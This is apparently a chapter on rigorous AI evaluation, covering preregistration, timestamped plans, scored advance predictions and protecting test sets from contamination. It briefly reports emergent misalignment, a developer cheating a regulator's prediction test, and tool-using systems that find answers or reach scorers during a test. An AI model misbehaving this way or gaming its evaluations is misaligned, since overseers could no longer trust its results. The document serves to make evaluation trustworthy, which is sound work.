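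The plan has to identify the model exactly. In a template for experiments with AI agents, Vaccaro asks for the full identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the plan should also give the version of the provider's interface and the date of access. If the model's weights are downloadable, the evaluator can record a hash of the file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and note whether the weights were compressed.

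The plan should include the prompts word for word, with the system message and any worked examples, since small changes in wording or layout can change a model's behaviour. If the model retrieves documents, the plan should also specify the collection and search method. It should list the decoding settings, including temperature and random seeds, and the inference budget, which covers maximum answer length, number of turns, time limits and retries. Vaccaro counts the budget as a separate degree of freedom because a larger one can change an agent's strategy as well as its score. An evaluator could produce the expected difference by giving one condition more tokens than another.

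If a model acts as judge, the evaluator records its version, its full prompt and what happens when it refuses or when several judges disagree. The evaluator also specifies the number of items, the number of runs per item and a stopping rule. Without a stopping rule, the evaluator could keep adding runs until the difference became significant. The plan also needs a rule for malformed, refused and filtered answers, such as excluding them, retrying them, marking them wrong or counting them separately.

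A decision rule turns the primary metric into a verdict, sometimes one the evaluator dislikes. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained small systems of four linked modules to test whether restricting what each module could read helped the system combine familiar arithmetic steps in new ways. In an earlier study, Marincat had required a median accuracy of at least 0.70 on three-step problems. The result was 0.6988, so Marincat recorded a failure. The new study, with its own registration and fresh problems, passed with a median of 1.000.

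The plan should also describe the work that preceded it. Vaccaro asks researchers how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have kept the one that happened to give the expected pattern. Similarly, an evaluator who intends to show that a finding holds across several models has to list them all beforehand and report the results for each.

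Finally, the evaluator writes down what they could conclude from each possible result, including the disappointing ones, so that they cannot adjust the wording afterwards to fit the result. Panossian (2026) did this for a randomised study of prompt formats in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, fixing the permitted wording of the claims at the same time as the methods.

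### A sample plan

The plan below is for an invented comparison of two models on open-ended chemistry questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B answers more of these questions correctly than model A |
| Models | Full version identifiers for A and B; access through each developer's own interface during one stated week |
| Prompt | The same for both models, attached word for word |
| Settings and budget | Temperature 1.0; one answer per question; at most 8,000 tokens; no tools |
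| Judge | Model C, fixed version, prompt attached; marks each answer right or wrong against a reference answer, without knowing which model wrote it |
| Sample | 1,000 questions; no analysis until both models have answered all of them |
| Exclusions and refusals | Refusals and cut-off answers count as wrong; after three failed requests, drop the question for both models |
| Validity gates | The judge marks 200 answers twice and gives the same mark at least 190 times; no more than 10 dropped questions |
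| Primary metric | B's accuracy minus A's, in percentage points |
| Pilot history | 100 other questions; three prompts tried on both models; kept the one with the fewest unmarkable answers; A got 60 right and B 64, with 20 questions that only one of them got right |
| If a gate fails | No conclusion about the models |
| If the 95% interval is entirely above zero | "B scored higher than A on this test, with these settings" |
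| If the 95% interval is entirely below zero | "A scored higher than B on this test, with these settings" |
| If the 90% interval is entirely within ±5 points | "Any difference on this test is smaller than 5 points" |
| Otherwise | "The test did not settle the question" |
| Exploratory | Results by topic |

If 20% of questions are discordant, as in the pilot, the standard error will be √(0.20 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. B would then need an observed lead of 2.8 points for statistical significance, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4.0 points. An observed difference of less than 2.7 points in either direction would count as equivalence.

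But a pilot of 100 questions can only narrow the discordance rate to between about 12% and 28%. At 28%, the detectable lead rises to 4.7 points, and an observed difference between about 2.2 and 3.3 points would be inconclusive. If the models disagree less often than in the pilot, a lead can be significant and still fall within the band, so the evaluator would report both conclusions. A judge whose true rate of repeating its marks is 98% would pass the gate more than 99% of the time, and one whose true rate is 90% would pass less than 1% of the time.

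The pilot entry also shows that the evaluator knew both models' pilot scores when choosing the prompt. The stated reason for the choice was unrelated to which model was ahead, but readers can judge whether the scores influenced it.

### Three templates

Vaccaro's template, PREP-Eval and the form by Hofman and colleagues differ mainly in when the researcher has to commit, and to what. With Vaccaro's template, the researcher registers once, before collecting data, and signs a statement that collection has not begun. If the design depends on a pilot, the researcher can register in stages, provided the rules for the next stage already exist. For example, the plan might state that the researcher will lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

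PREP-Eval covers a whole project in six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The team registers the first three, publicly or privately, and at the end files a report that explains every departure from them. The protocol includes much that the other two templates leave out, such as who has a stake in the result, whether the team has secured access to the model, and what to do if the findings are inconclusive.

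The protocol puts pilot tests in the fourth phase, after registration. The fifth phase begins with a first look at the data, after which the team may adjust the analysis. Carro and colleagues accept such changes as long as the team documents and explains them. But this means a team could follow the protocol and still replace its registered analysis after exploring the results. The new analysis would be exploratory, however well the team documented it. A team that wants a confirmatory result should pilot before registering, or amend the plan between the pilot and the full run.

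Carro and colleagues apply PREP-Eval to five existing studies, which they reconstructed afterwards, and one hypothetical case. These examples show how to fill in the steps but provide no evidence on whether using the protocol makes evaluations more reliable.

Hofman and colleagues designed their form for researchers who train a model to predict some outcome. These researchers usually divide their data into a training set for fitting candidate models, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set, which they should use only once, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. Requiring them to name the final model before training would defeat the purpose of the first two sets. The form therefore has two phases:

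- **Phase A, before training.** The researcher records the research question, the outcome, the predictors, how the training and test sets are made up, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. Before this point, the researcher may check the data for missing values and the range of each variable, but not for relations between predictors and outcome.
- **Phase B, after validation and before opening the test data.** The researcher records the chosen method, its settings and random seed, any secondary analyses, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to phase A.

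In the worked example, a researcher predicting who survived the Titanic disaster commits in phase A to using all 11 available features, then discloses in phase B that they dropped sex and age. The same two phases would suit an evaluator who has to develop a prompt or scaffold before a test. The evaluator would commit to the claim, metric and test items in phase A, and to the finished prompt or scaffold in phase B.

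### Six students and a form

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the form, each in a 90-minute session. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a school survey with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible predictors. The students received the training data beforehand with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study each variable without discovering which predictors were associated with which outcomes.

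The students had more trouble with phase A than with phase B. One wanted to register the problem as both classification and regression. The researchers had to remind several others to commit to particular variables or transformations before training. Some named a metric without specifying whether they would report it for each class or averaged over all classes. Another student registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean, later decided the mode (the most common value) would be better, but used the mean because of the plan. Preregistration is meant to constrain choices in this way, though here it may have made the model worse.

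At the end, the researchers asked what the students would do if accuracy on the test data was lower than expected. Three would have kept to the plan and looked for the cause without reporting new scores from repeated use of the test set. The other three described steps likely to compromise their estimates unless they reported the steps fully. One would have tried a smaller model, another would have varied the settings and tested combinations of features, and the third would have used test accuracy to see whether changes helped. Two of these three thought they could keep updating the registration, even though the researchers had explained its purpose in the same session.

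Five of the six students saw benefits in the form, and four of them said it would reduce machine learning's equivalent of p-hacking. The study had no comparison group, and the answers about test data were hypothetical, so it cannot measure how much overfitting the form prevents. It does show how people can misunderstand a plan they have just written. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is what one would expect if registration curbs selective analysis, but Hofman and colleagues caution that researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

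### Proving the order of events

Readers also need evidence that the plan came before the results. The simplest source is a public registry. The Open Science Framework and AsPredicted produce a time-stamped copy of a plan, which the author can publish immediately or keep private at first. A third-party archive can do the same for code and data. Marincat put the protocol, analysis code and decision rules in a public repository. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, copied it before Marincat drew the random seed that generated the test problems.

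An evaluator who cannot publish a plan, perhaps because it contains test questions, can publish its hash instead. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. When the evaluator releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. If the plan is easy to guess, such as a single pass mark, outsiders could hash every likely version until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

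A hash contains no date, so somebody other than the evaluator has to record when it existed. Under the RFC 3161 standard, a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time. OpenTimestamps, a free service, anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain.

PRML, a format for registering evaluation criteria, combines these tools. Its developer explains in a funding appeal on Manifund that nine fields go into a file, which is then given a SHA-256 hash and an RFC 3161 timestamp. The developer claims that this proves the evaluator fixed the criterion first, not that the result is correct. Even this claim is slightly too strong, because PRML cannot yet tie the commitment to evidence from the run. For example, an evaluator could finish a run on Monday, timestamp the threshold on Tuesday and publish both on Wednesday. The developer acknowledges this gap and wants funding to close it.

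Panossian also found a way to date part of the experiment. Random bits decided which prompt format went into which slot, and the bits came from a specified future output of the Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers run by the US standards institute NIST. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments, before those bits existed, so nobody could have known the assignment when writing the plan. This method does not date the model calls or rule out earlier trial runs.

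Commit dates are much weaker evidence. Git stores each set of changes to a project's files as a dated "commit", and Hofman and colleagues suggest that committing their two forms to a code repository could serve as lightweight registration. But Git takes the date from the author's own computer, where the author can set it to anything. Each commit includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing all the later ones, but an author can rewrite the whole history and upload the new version. Marincat therefore describes the Git times in the study's records as supplied metadata, not as third-party receipts. The evaluator can solve the problem by having an outside archive copy the repository before the run.

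A timestamp doesn't show how many other plans the evaluator made. Someone could privately register one plan that predicts a win for model A and another that predicts a win for model B, then publish whichever came true. Both registrations would be genuine and correctly dated. With eight plans that each use a different metric, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, if the models were equally good and the metrics independent. Hashes make this easier because a published hash doesn't reveal the plan's contents.

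Private registration also has honest uses, such as protecting an idea from competitors. An evaluator who needs secrecy can file the plan with a funder or journal that accepts only one per study, or announce in advance one place where all commitments for the study will appear. A signed list of every registration is a weaker safeguard, but an evaluator who leaves one out has made a false statement.

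### Amendments

An evaluator who finds a mistake in a registered plan should leave the original unchanged and add a dated amendment. The amendment should give the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and which results anyone had seen by then.

The last item became important in Marincat's confirmation study. The plan was to train sixty systems and run the final evaluation only after all sixty had finished. Instead, the software evaluated each system as soon as its training ended, so 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last system was ready, and Marincat saw summaries of the results. Later, the program that compiled the results stopped because a file prepared before the run listed 1,224 cases for a side test, while the evaluation had produced 2,448. The file contained an outdated multiplier of two where the frozen specification had four. Marincat corrected the file with the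 approval of a separate AI reviewer, deposited the correction, and 33 seconds later started the program that computed the verdict.

The correction was probably harmless. The correct number followed from the frozen specification and played no part in training or scoring. For the main result, the plan required an advantage of at least 0.20 in at least 11 of the 12 matched pairs, and the smallest advantage in any pair was 0.39. Still, Marincat discloses having seen outcomes before making the change. Software that blocked the evaluation until all sixty systems existed would have enforced the embargo.

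A long list of amendments is harder to judge. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) logged 147 amendments in an audit of how scoring choices change the rankings of language-processing systems. They report their failed predictions. For example, they expected a correlation of at least 0.7 between two quantities and found −0.96. They explain that the test used only six data points from two tasks and could not have settled the question either way. They also sort their findings into tiers, with preregistered results that passed an audit at the top.

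Lu and colleagues combined several translation metrics into a single reading and found it equivalent to the best individual metric, within a margin of 0.10. They disclose that they chose the margin after the freeze, and label the result exploratory. The choice affects the conclusion because, with a margin of 0.05, the result for German to English passes under one method of computing the interval and fails under another. Few readers will check all 147 entries, so it helps that Lu and colleagues also disclose the amendments affecting a hypothesis where they report its result.

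Panossian hypothesized that explicit instructions would lead two models to write more similar programs than connected prose would. Under the plan, whether the run was valid was judged separately from whether it supported this hypothesis. The study had two stages, each with 13 validity gates and 27 criteria for support, and every criterion had to hold under two versions of the analysis. Separating the two judgments makes it hard for a researcher to blame a disappointing result on a faulty run, or to overlook a faulty run because the result is welcome.

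The hypothesis clearly failed. The first stage passed all 13 gates but met only three or four of the 27 criteria, depending on the analysis. The second passed 12 gates and met six criteria under each analysis.

The second stage failed the gate that required a single execution attempt, because Panossian repeated three steps that had timed out while checking stored timestamp files. The study's software therefore marked the stage "INVALID". Panossian argues that the repeats did not affect the data and treats the stage as valid. The argument is plausible, and Panossian had little to gain from it because the result was negative. It would have deserved more suspicion if the stage had supported the hypothesis. An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating in the plan whether failing each gate voids the run, requires a repeat or only requires disclosure.

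PRML's developer also had to amend the criterion for continuing the project. The funding page originally set a deadline of 1 December 2026. A correction dated 29 August moved it to 1 February 2027 and added paid work as a way to meet the criterion. The developer made the correction visible and explained that an internal record already contained both changes. But only the developer controls that record, so it has the same weakness as a commit date.

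### Objections and replies

Some researchers fear that preregistration will discourage discovery, since many surprising behaviours of AI models were found during unplanned exploration. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and publish what they find if they label it exploratory. They can then test it in a new registered study. One of the six students worried that the form would have ruled out an earlier project on transformer networks, then realised that the project was exploratory and would not have needed the form. Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for purely exploratory work, for evaluations with very short deadlines, and for routine evaluations whose methods and decision criteria are already standard.

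The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning argue that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because cost used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try, and registration can now provide that limit. Vaccaro compares these experiments with meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of published studies, where rerunning an analysis is also almost free and registration has wide support.

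Machine-learning researchers often rely on published code for credibility. Code lets others reproduce the reported run, but it does not show the prompts, models and settings that the researcher tried and abandoned. Any single registered set-up is still an arbitrary choice among thousands. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. A plan can specify an estimate with its interval, or a measure of predictive accuracy, instead of a significance test.

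Writing a plan takes time, and two of the students mentioned the burden. Carro and colleagues answer that most of this work would come later anyway, and that doing it before expensive data collection can reveal that the analysis would have too few data points.

Delay is a more serious problem for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the results, if the authors follow the plan. Gundersen, a computer scientist, considered the case against them in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Registered reports do not suit theoretical work or research that does not yet have a hypothesis. The extra round of review slows work on new ideas, and most AI conferences review papers only once, with a single deadline.

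Gundersen nevertheless could not build a case against registered reports and concluded that journals should offer them. In an earlier survey that Gundersen cites, 81% of research at the top AI conferences was experimental, so the method would apply to much of the field. Gundersen checked 20 leading AI journals and found that none offered registered reports, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. Hofman and colleagues mention that workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried the idea in 2020 and 2021, reviewing and accepting papers before the authors ran the experiments.

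The objection that preregistration gives false assurance is harder to answer. A researcher can register a poor metric or an unrepresentative test, and can depart from the plan without telling anyone. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post about the form she helped to design, Jessica Hullman calls preregistration "an honor system" and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science. One student pointed out that researchers could lie about what they had already tried, or split the data differently from the way they described. The same student proposed logging and timestamping each step of data preparation and training, which would supply some of the evidence about the run that a timestamped plan lacks. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a dated record makes deception riskier, especially if they also have to share raw outputs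 and code.

Hullman hopes that researchers will adopt the form because it helps them avoid accidental overfitting. An honour system is enough for that purpose, but not when a developer uses a registered evaluation to persuade a customer or regulator, who would need dates from a third party, records of the run, and someone independent to compare the finished report with the plan.

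## Stating predictions in advance and scoring them

An advance prediction is a scorable expectation that someone records before the result is known. A registered plan specifies how an evaluator will reach a verdict but need not predict the verdict, so an evaluator could follow the sample chemistry plan perfectly whichever model won. A prediction can be wrong even in a flawless study, so it tests whether the evaluator understands the system well enough to anticipate its behaviour.

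### What makes a prediction informative

The prediction "Model B will perform better" is likely to be right if B is newer and newer models usually win. It also leaves room for argument, because a lead of 0.2 points or a lead on a single topic might count as better. A more informative prediction would give a direction, a range and a probability, for example, "B's accuracy will exceed A's by 3 to 5 points, with 70% probability, under the registered rules for refusals and exclusions." The evaluator should also add a rule for who decides whether the prediction came true and what happens if the study fails a validity gate. Declaring the prediction void in that case is reasonable if the rule says so beforehand.

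A prediction is most useful when a rival explanation predicts a different result. Suppose model B might outscore model A because it knows more chemistry, or because it writes longer answers and the judge favours length. Predicting that B will lead can't help distinguish these explanations, because both predict it. The evaluator could instead limit both models to 100 words and predict that at least half of B's lead will remain. If that result has an 80% chance under the knowledge explanation and a 20% chance under the length explanation, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the knowledge explanation by four. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would now give the knowledge explanation an 80% probability.

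### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities were from what happened. For a single yes-or-no prediction it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across predictions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose B turns out to lead A by 3.4 points but trail on one topic. The table shows the scores for the evaluator's three predictions and compares them with those of a baseline forecaster who knows only that B is the newer model.

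| Prediction | Evaluator | Baseline | Outcome | Evaluator's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B will score higher than A | 95% | 95% | True | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B will lead by 3 to 5 points | 70% | 25% | True | 0.09 | 0.5625 |
| B will lead on every topic | 20% | 40% | False | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.044 | 0.242 |

The evaluator gains nothing over the baseline by predicting that B will score higher, and even complete certainty would have improved that score by only 0.0025. Most of the advantage comes from predicting that B will lead by 3 to 5 points, which was riskier. If B had led by 6 points, the evaluator would have scored 0.49 on that prediction, worse than the baseline forecaster's 0.0625.

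Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100% (lower is better). Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. But three predictions, especially about the same run, are far too few to show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. One way to check is to collect many predictions made at around 70% and see whether about seven in ten came true.

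### Forecasts before METR's trial

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found in a trial of AI-assisted programming that well-informed people can be confidently wrong. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

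Before the assignment, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and on average they expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. The researchers also described the study in detail to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

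Without the recorded forecasts, people could easily have called the slowdown obvious in hindsight, since the developers were experts working on code they already knew. The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they could tell which tasks suited it better. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

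The researchers also used the forecasts to correct the result. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but the developers' forecasts showed that the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. The adjustment was possible only because the developers had made the forecasts before learning which tasks would allow AI.

Becker and colleagues paid the experts for accuracy. Each expert guessed the ratio of time without AI to time with AI, and most could earn $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero. An expert who expected AI to cut times by 39% would have guessed 1.64. The measured ratio was 0.84, so that expert would have earned about $18.

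The minimum payment of zero makes this rule improper, as the researchers acknowledge. Consider an expert who sees an 80% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 4. The expert's mean estimate is 1.6, but reporting 1.6 would earn $25.60 on average, while reporting 1 would earn $40. The payment is zero for any error of 1 or more, so the expert does better by ignoring the less likely case.

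METR's later findings weakly suggest a speed-up. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the original trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Many developers did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size. These results do not change the score of the original forecasts, which were about one trial with early-2025 tools.

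A forecast can also be scored only as accurately as its outcome is measured. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work. On one question, the median answer was 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether their expectations match their later impressions, but not whether either is accurate. Such impressions can be far off, as in the 2025 trial, where developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

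### Surveys for unexpected findings

Researchers can't record a prediction about something they discover by accident. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), this is how Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on insecure code starts to misbehave much more broadly. Researchers can still survey colleagues who haven't heard the result, as that team did before publishing. The survey should mix the real result with plausible alternatives, because asking about a single strange outcome suggests that it happened. If experts rate the real result as unlikely, this shows that it wasn't obvious beforehand, but doesn't explain it or make it more reliable.

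### Testing the predictor

If experts can misjudge a result this badly, a developer's assurance that a model will behave safely after release should be tested too. Chan proposes such a test, called a prediction evaluation, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The predictor sees the results of some tests on a model, then forecasts the results of different tests. The aim is to find out whether the people relying on an evaluation know how its results carry over to new situations.

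In Chan's main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a high-risk model and submits the model along with its test results. The regulator builds new tests for the same type of task, with more varied inputs. It describes each test in detail, and the developer predicts "yes" or "no" on whether the model will succeed. If the developer runs the tests, the regulator has to make sure nobody adjusts the results to fit the predictions.

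The developer could cheat by running the tests before predicting the results. Chan suggests that the regulator keep the developer in a monitored environment while it makes its predictions. The regulator could also give only a general description of the tests, or limit the developer's time, computing power and access to the model. But if the restrictions are too severe, even a developer that understands its model well will fail.

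Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as evidence of poor understanding. With few questions, though, a predictor can score well above 50% by chance. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 14 of 20 right about 6% of the time. A predictor can also beat 50% without understanding the model when most of the answers are the same. If the model succeeds on 85 of 100 tests, always answering "yes" will be 85% accurate. Chan's other baseline, a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute, largely solves this problem. If the developer gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the regulator could also see whether the developer knew which answers were uncertain.

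Bad predictions weaken a developer's safety claims. The regulator might respond by asking for more tests, requiring closer monitoring after release, or blocking the release until the developer's predictions improve. Good predictions strengthen the claims less than bad ones weaken them, because tests differ from real use and users will do things that no regulator thought to include.

Underestimating a dangerous ability may cause more harm than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each forecast, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

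Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth running. A regulator could run a wider range of tests instead, and testing individual developers would reveal little if nearly everyone predicts equally badly. The post reports no trial of the method, and Chan suggests that developers start with low-stakes experiments on their own evaluations.

### A scorecard from a study of code review

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) stated predictions in advance for a study of AI systems that look for bugs in code. Kwon planted bugs in eight files and tested each set-up three times per file, for 24 runs per set-up. In one set-up, two models each reviewed the code once. In two others, each model then revised its list of findings, either with or without seeing the other model's list. The fourth set-up was an outside tool.

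Kwon wrote predictions in files beforehand and stored a hash of each file. The files are not public, so readers depend on Kwon's account of what they contain and when they were written. The table gives the five predictions from one file, plus a prediction of 8 to 11 bugs from an earlier one.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With one pass, the verification stage will settle 65–80% of claims | 67.2% | Correct |
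| With one pass, 6–11% of claims will be false | 0 of 128 | Wrong |
| Two passes with shared lists will find the bug at least as often as one pass | 18 runs against 14 | Correct |
| Two passes with shared lists will find the bug in 8–11 runs | 18 runs | Wrong |
| If sharing lists helps, that set-up will beat the one with hidden lists; if they are "similar", the second attempt is the cause | 18 runs against 22 | "Similar", by a criterion chosen afterwards |
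| Fewer than half of the claims will come with a disproof condition that a reader could check within the file | 152 of 178 | Wrong |

All three wrong predictions were too pessimistic about the system. Kwon first blamed a single lenient scorer, a language model that had judged whether each claim was true and whether its disproof condition could be checked. Leniency could explain two of the misses but not the third, because a keyword search had counted the bugs. An adversarial review of the draft caught the mistake.

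Kwon also tested the scorer on 12 real claims altered to be false and 12 unaltered ones. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 of the true ones and left one undecided. This makes leniency a less likely reason for the zero error rate, but with only 12 false claims tested, the scorer could still be failing to reject up to about a quarter of false claims. The test did not cover judgements about disproof conditions. Kwon now says the cause of all three misses is unknown.

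Keeping score was also difficult. Kwon initially attributed all three misses to the file with five predictions, but only two came from it. One section corrects this, but the conclusion still refers to three misses out of five. The test of the scorer had four sealed predictions. Two were wrong, and an early draft omitted one of them.

Kwon also recorded a correct prediction as a miss. The prediction was that two passes would take 1.5 to 2 times as long as one. The first calculation gave 2.2 to 2.4 times, but it omitted part of each run. The corrected figure was about 1.6 to 2.0 times. An evaluator should therefore check the measurement as carefully after a miss as after a hit, and publish both calculations if the verdict changes.

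### Loose branches and late predictions

Kwon's rule did not define "similar". After seeing the data, Kwon took it to mean "not statistically different". The study could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, so a fairly large real difference would usually have counted as similar under that reading. Kwon therefore dropped the claim that sharing lists helped, but did not conclude that the second attempt was the cause, even though the sealed rule required that conclusion.

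The rule also had no branch for hidden lists doing clearly better, the direction in which the results leaned. An evaluator can avoid such gaps by assigning every possible result to a branch before the run, as the sample chemistry plan does, and saying which branch each account predicts.

A prediction made after seeing some of the data needs a tougher baseline. In the chemistry example, the evaluator may use the pilot scores to predict the main result, but should disclose them and compare the prediction with one from someone else who has seen them. Otherwise, what the evaluator learned from the pilot will look like insight.

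The timing was worse for one of Kwon's files, which set out how to judge the outside tool. Kwon last sealed it more than four minutes after scoring began, when seven of the eight batches already had scores. The file predicted that at least 2.7% of the tool's claims would be false, and the result was 1.1%. Kwon first argued that the failed prediction showed the file hadn't been rewritten to suit the results, but someone could have changed the judging rule and left the prediction alone. Kwon withdrew the argument and labelled the timing of the rule unverified.

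A prediction can also fail because it assumes the wrong baseline. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a language model to refuse to act on an analysis whose causal claim the evidence did not support. Yin expected the untrained model to almost never refuse correctly, based on tests that didn't ask it to assess the claim. When the prompt did ask, the untrained model was right 75% to 85% of the time, which left little room for training to show an effect.

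### Reporting every prediction

An evaluator who makes many predictions and reports only the successes can look skilled by luck, just as one who tries many analyses can find a significant result. Suppose someone makes ten predictions at 70% and five come true. The average Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time, but it improves to 0.09 if only the five successes are counted. The report should therefore list every prediction in its original wording, with its probability, date, result and verdict, including any that became void or that the evaluator could not resolve.

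Yin's report lists eight predictions frozen on 1 September 2026, according to records that no third party certified. Two of them failed. Yin expected training to help more on questions with a definite answer, but the gain was 28 percentage points on those questions and 75 on the others. Yin also expected a model trained on prompts that revealed the marking criterion to do much worse when prompts omitted it, but its performance fell by at most about 5 points, below the registered threshold of 10.

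In the main result, correct refusals rose from 25% to 100%, in 40 cases per model, on prompts that told the model to act and did not ask for an assessment. But Yin added that form of the test three or four days after the freeze. Yin discloses this and separates the original predictions from later additions and from interpretations written after the data existed, so readers can see that Yin had predicted an improvement, but not on this particular test.

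### When a prediction comes true

A correct prediction supports an explanation only to the extent that other explanations would lead to a different result. Yin compared three explanations for why the trained model might refuse more often. The first was that general training in reasoning would be enough, but a model with that training refused correctly in only 10% of cases, fewer than the untrained model. The second was that the improvement would fade or reverse once the training signal was gone, but Yin did not run the experiment that could have tested this. Yin therefore calls the third explanation, that the model had absorbed the training signal, best-supported but not proven.

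Yin predicted that "boundary reward" would increase correct refusals. The model learned first from example answers and then from rewards given by an automatic judge. As predicted, the fully trained model refused correctly every time. But a copy that had learned only from the examples also scored 100%, so the test could not show that the rewards had contributed anything.

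## Keeping test items, scorers and models out of reach

A registered plan does not prevent a model from being trained on the test questions, or a developer from trying thirty versions and submitting the one that scored best. Safeguards against both problems rely on the fact that people cannot fit their choices to something they could not see or that did not yet exist.

An evaluator can guard against fitting and gaming by hiding the test items, writing them after the developer has finalized the model, limiting how much developers learn from each submission, or committing to run a study on a model that is still unreleased. If the tested system can run code and use tools, the evaluator also has to keep the answers and the scorer out of its reach.

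### Hidden test sets

The evaluator keeps the items private and publishes only the scores so that developers can't train on the items. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could store them. A promise not to keep them helps, but running the model on the evaluator's own hardware is safer.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. That benchmark was public, and such flaws would be even harder to find in a private one. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing a sample of the items and a hash of the full set, then releasing the rest after retiring the test.

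*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five kinds according to the safeguard each one defeats. Even perfect secrecy blocks only one of them.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, even if reworded or translated | None | Hiding the items |
| Derivative | The documents the item came from | Hiding the items | Checking where the sources have appeared; questions that combine several sources |
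| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | Checking the sources, which predate the outcome | Questions still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar items with the same pattern | Writing new items after training | Altered versions that test the same ability |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | All of the above | Isolating the system, cleaning its environment and reading the transcripts |

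A private medical benchmark built from published case reports can suffer derivative contamination even if nobody leaks its questions. The reports may be in the model's training data, which would let it recall the diagnosis without reasoning about the case. Rewording leaked items also offers little protection. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's performance to the level of GPT-4.

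A registered audit of 41 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports examined how often developers and evaluators disclose such problems. Two outside coders applied a fixed manual. Of the 38 documents kept, 5% fully reported controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds of problem. Agreement between the coders was low, ranging from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight variables on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one coder repeated some of the work, agreement with the first attempt was 0.84. The low figures partly reflect how rarely some disclosures occur, but that does not explain the poor agreement on acquired contamination, where the coders often disagreed about whether the category applied. The classification is therefore more useful as a checklist for an evaluator than as a way to grade other people's reports.

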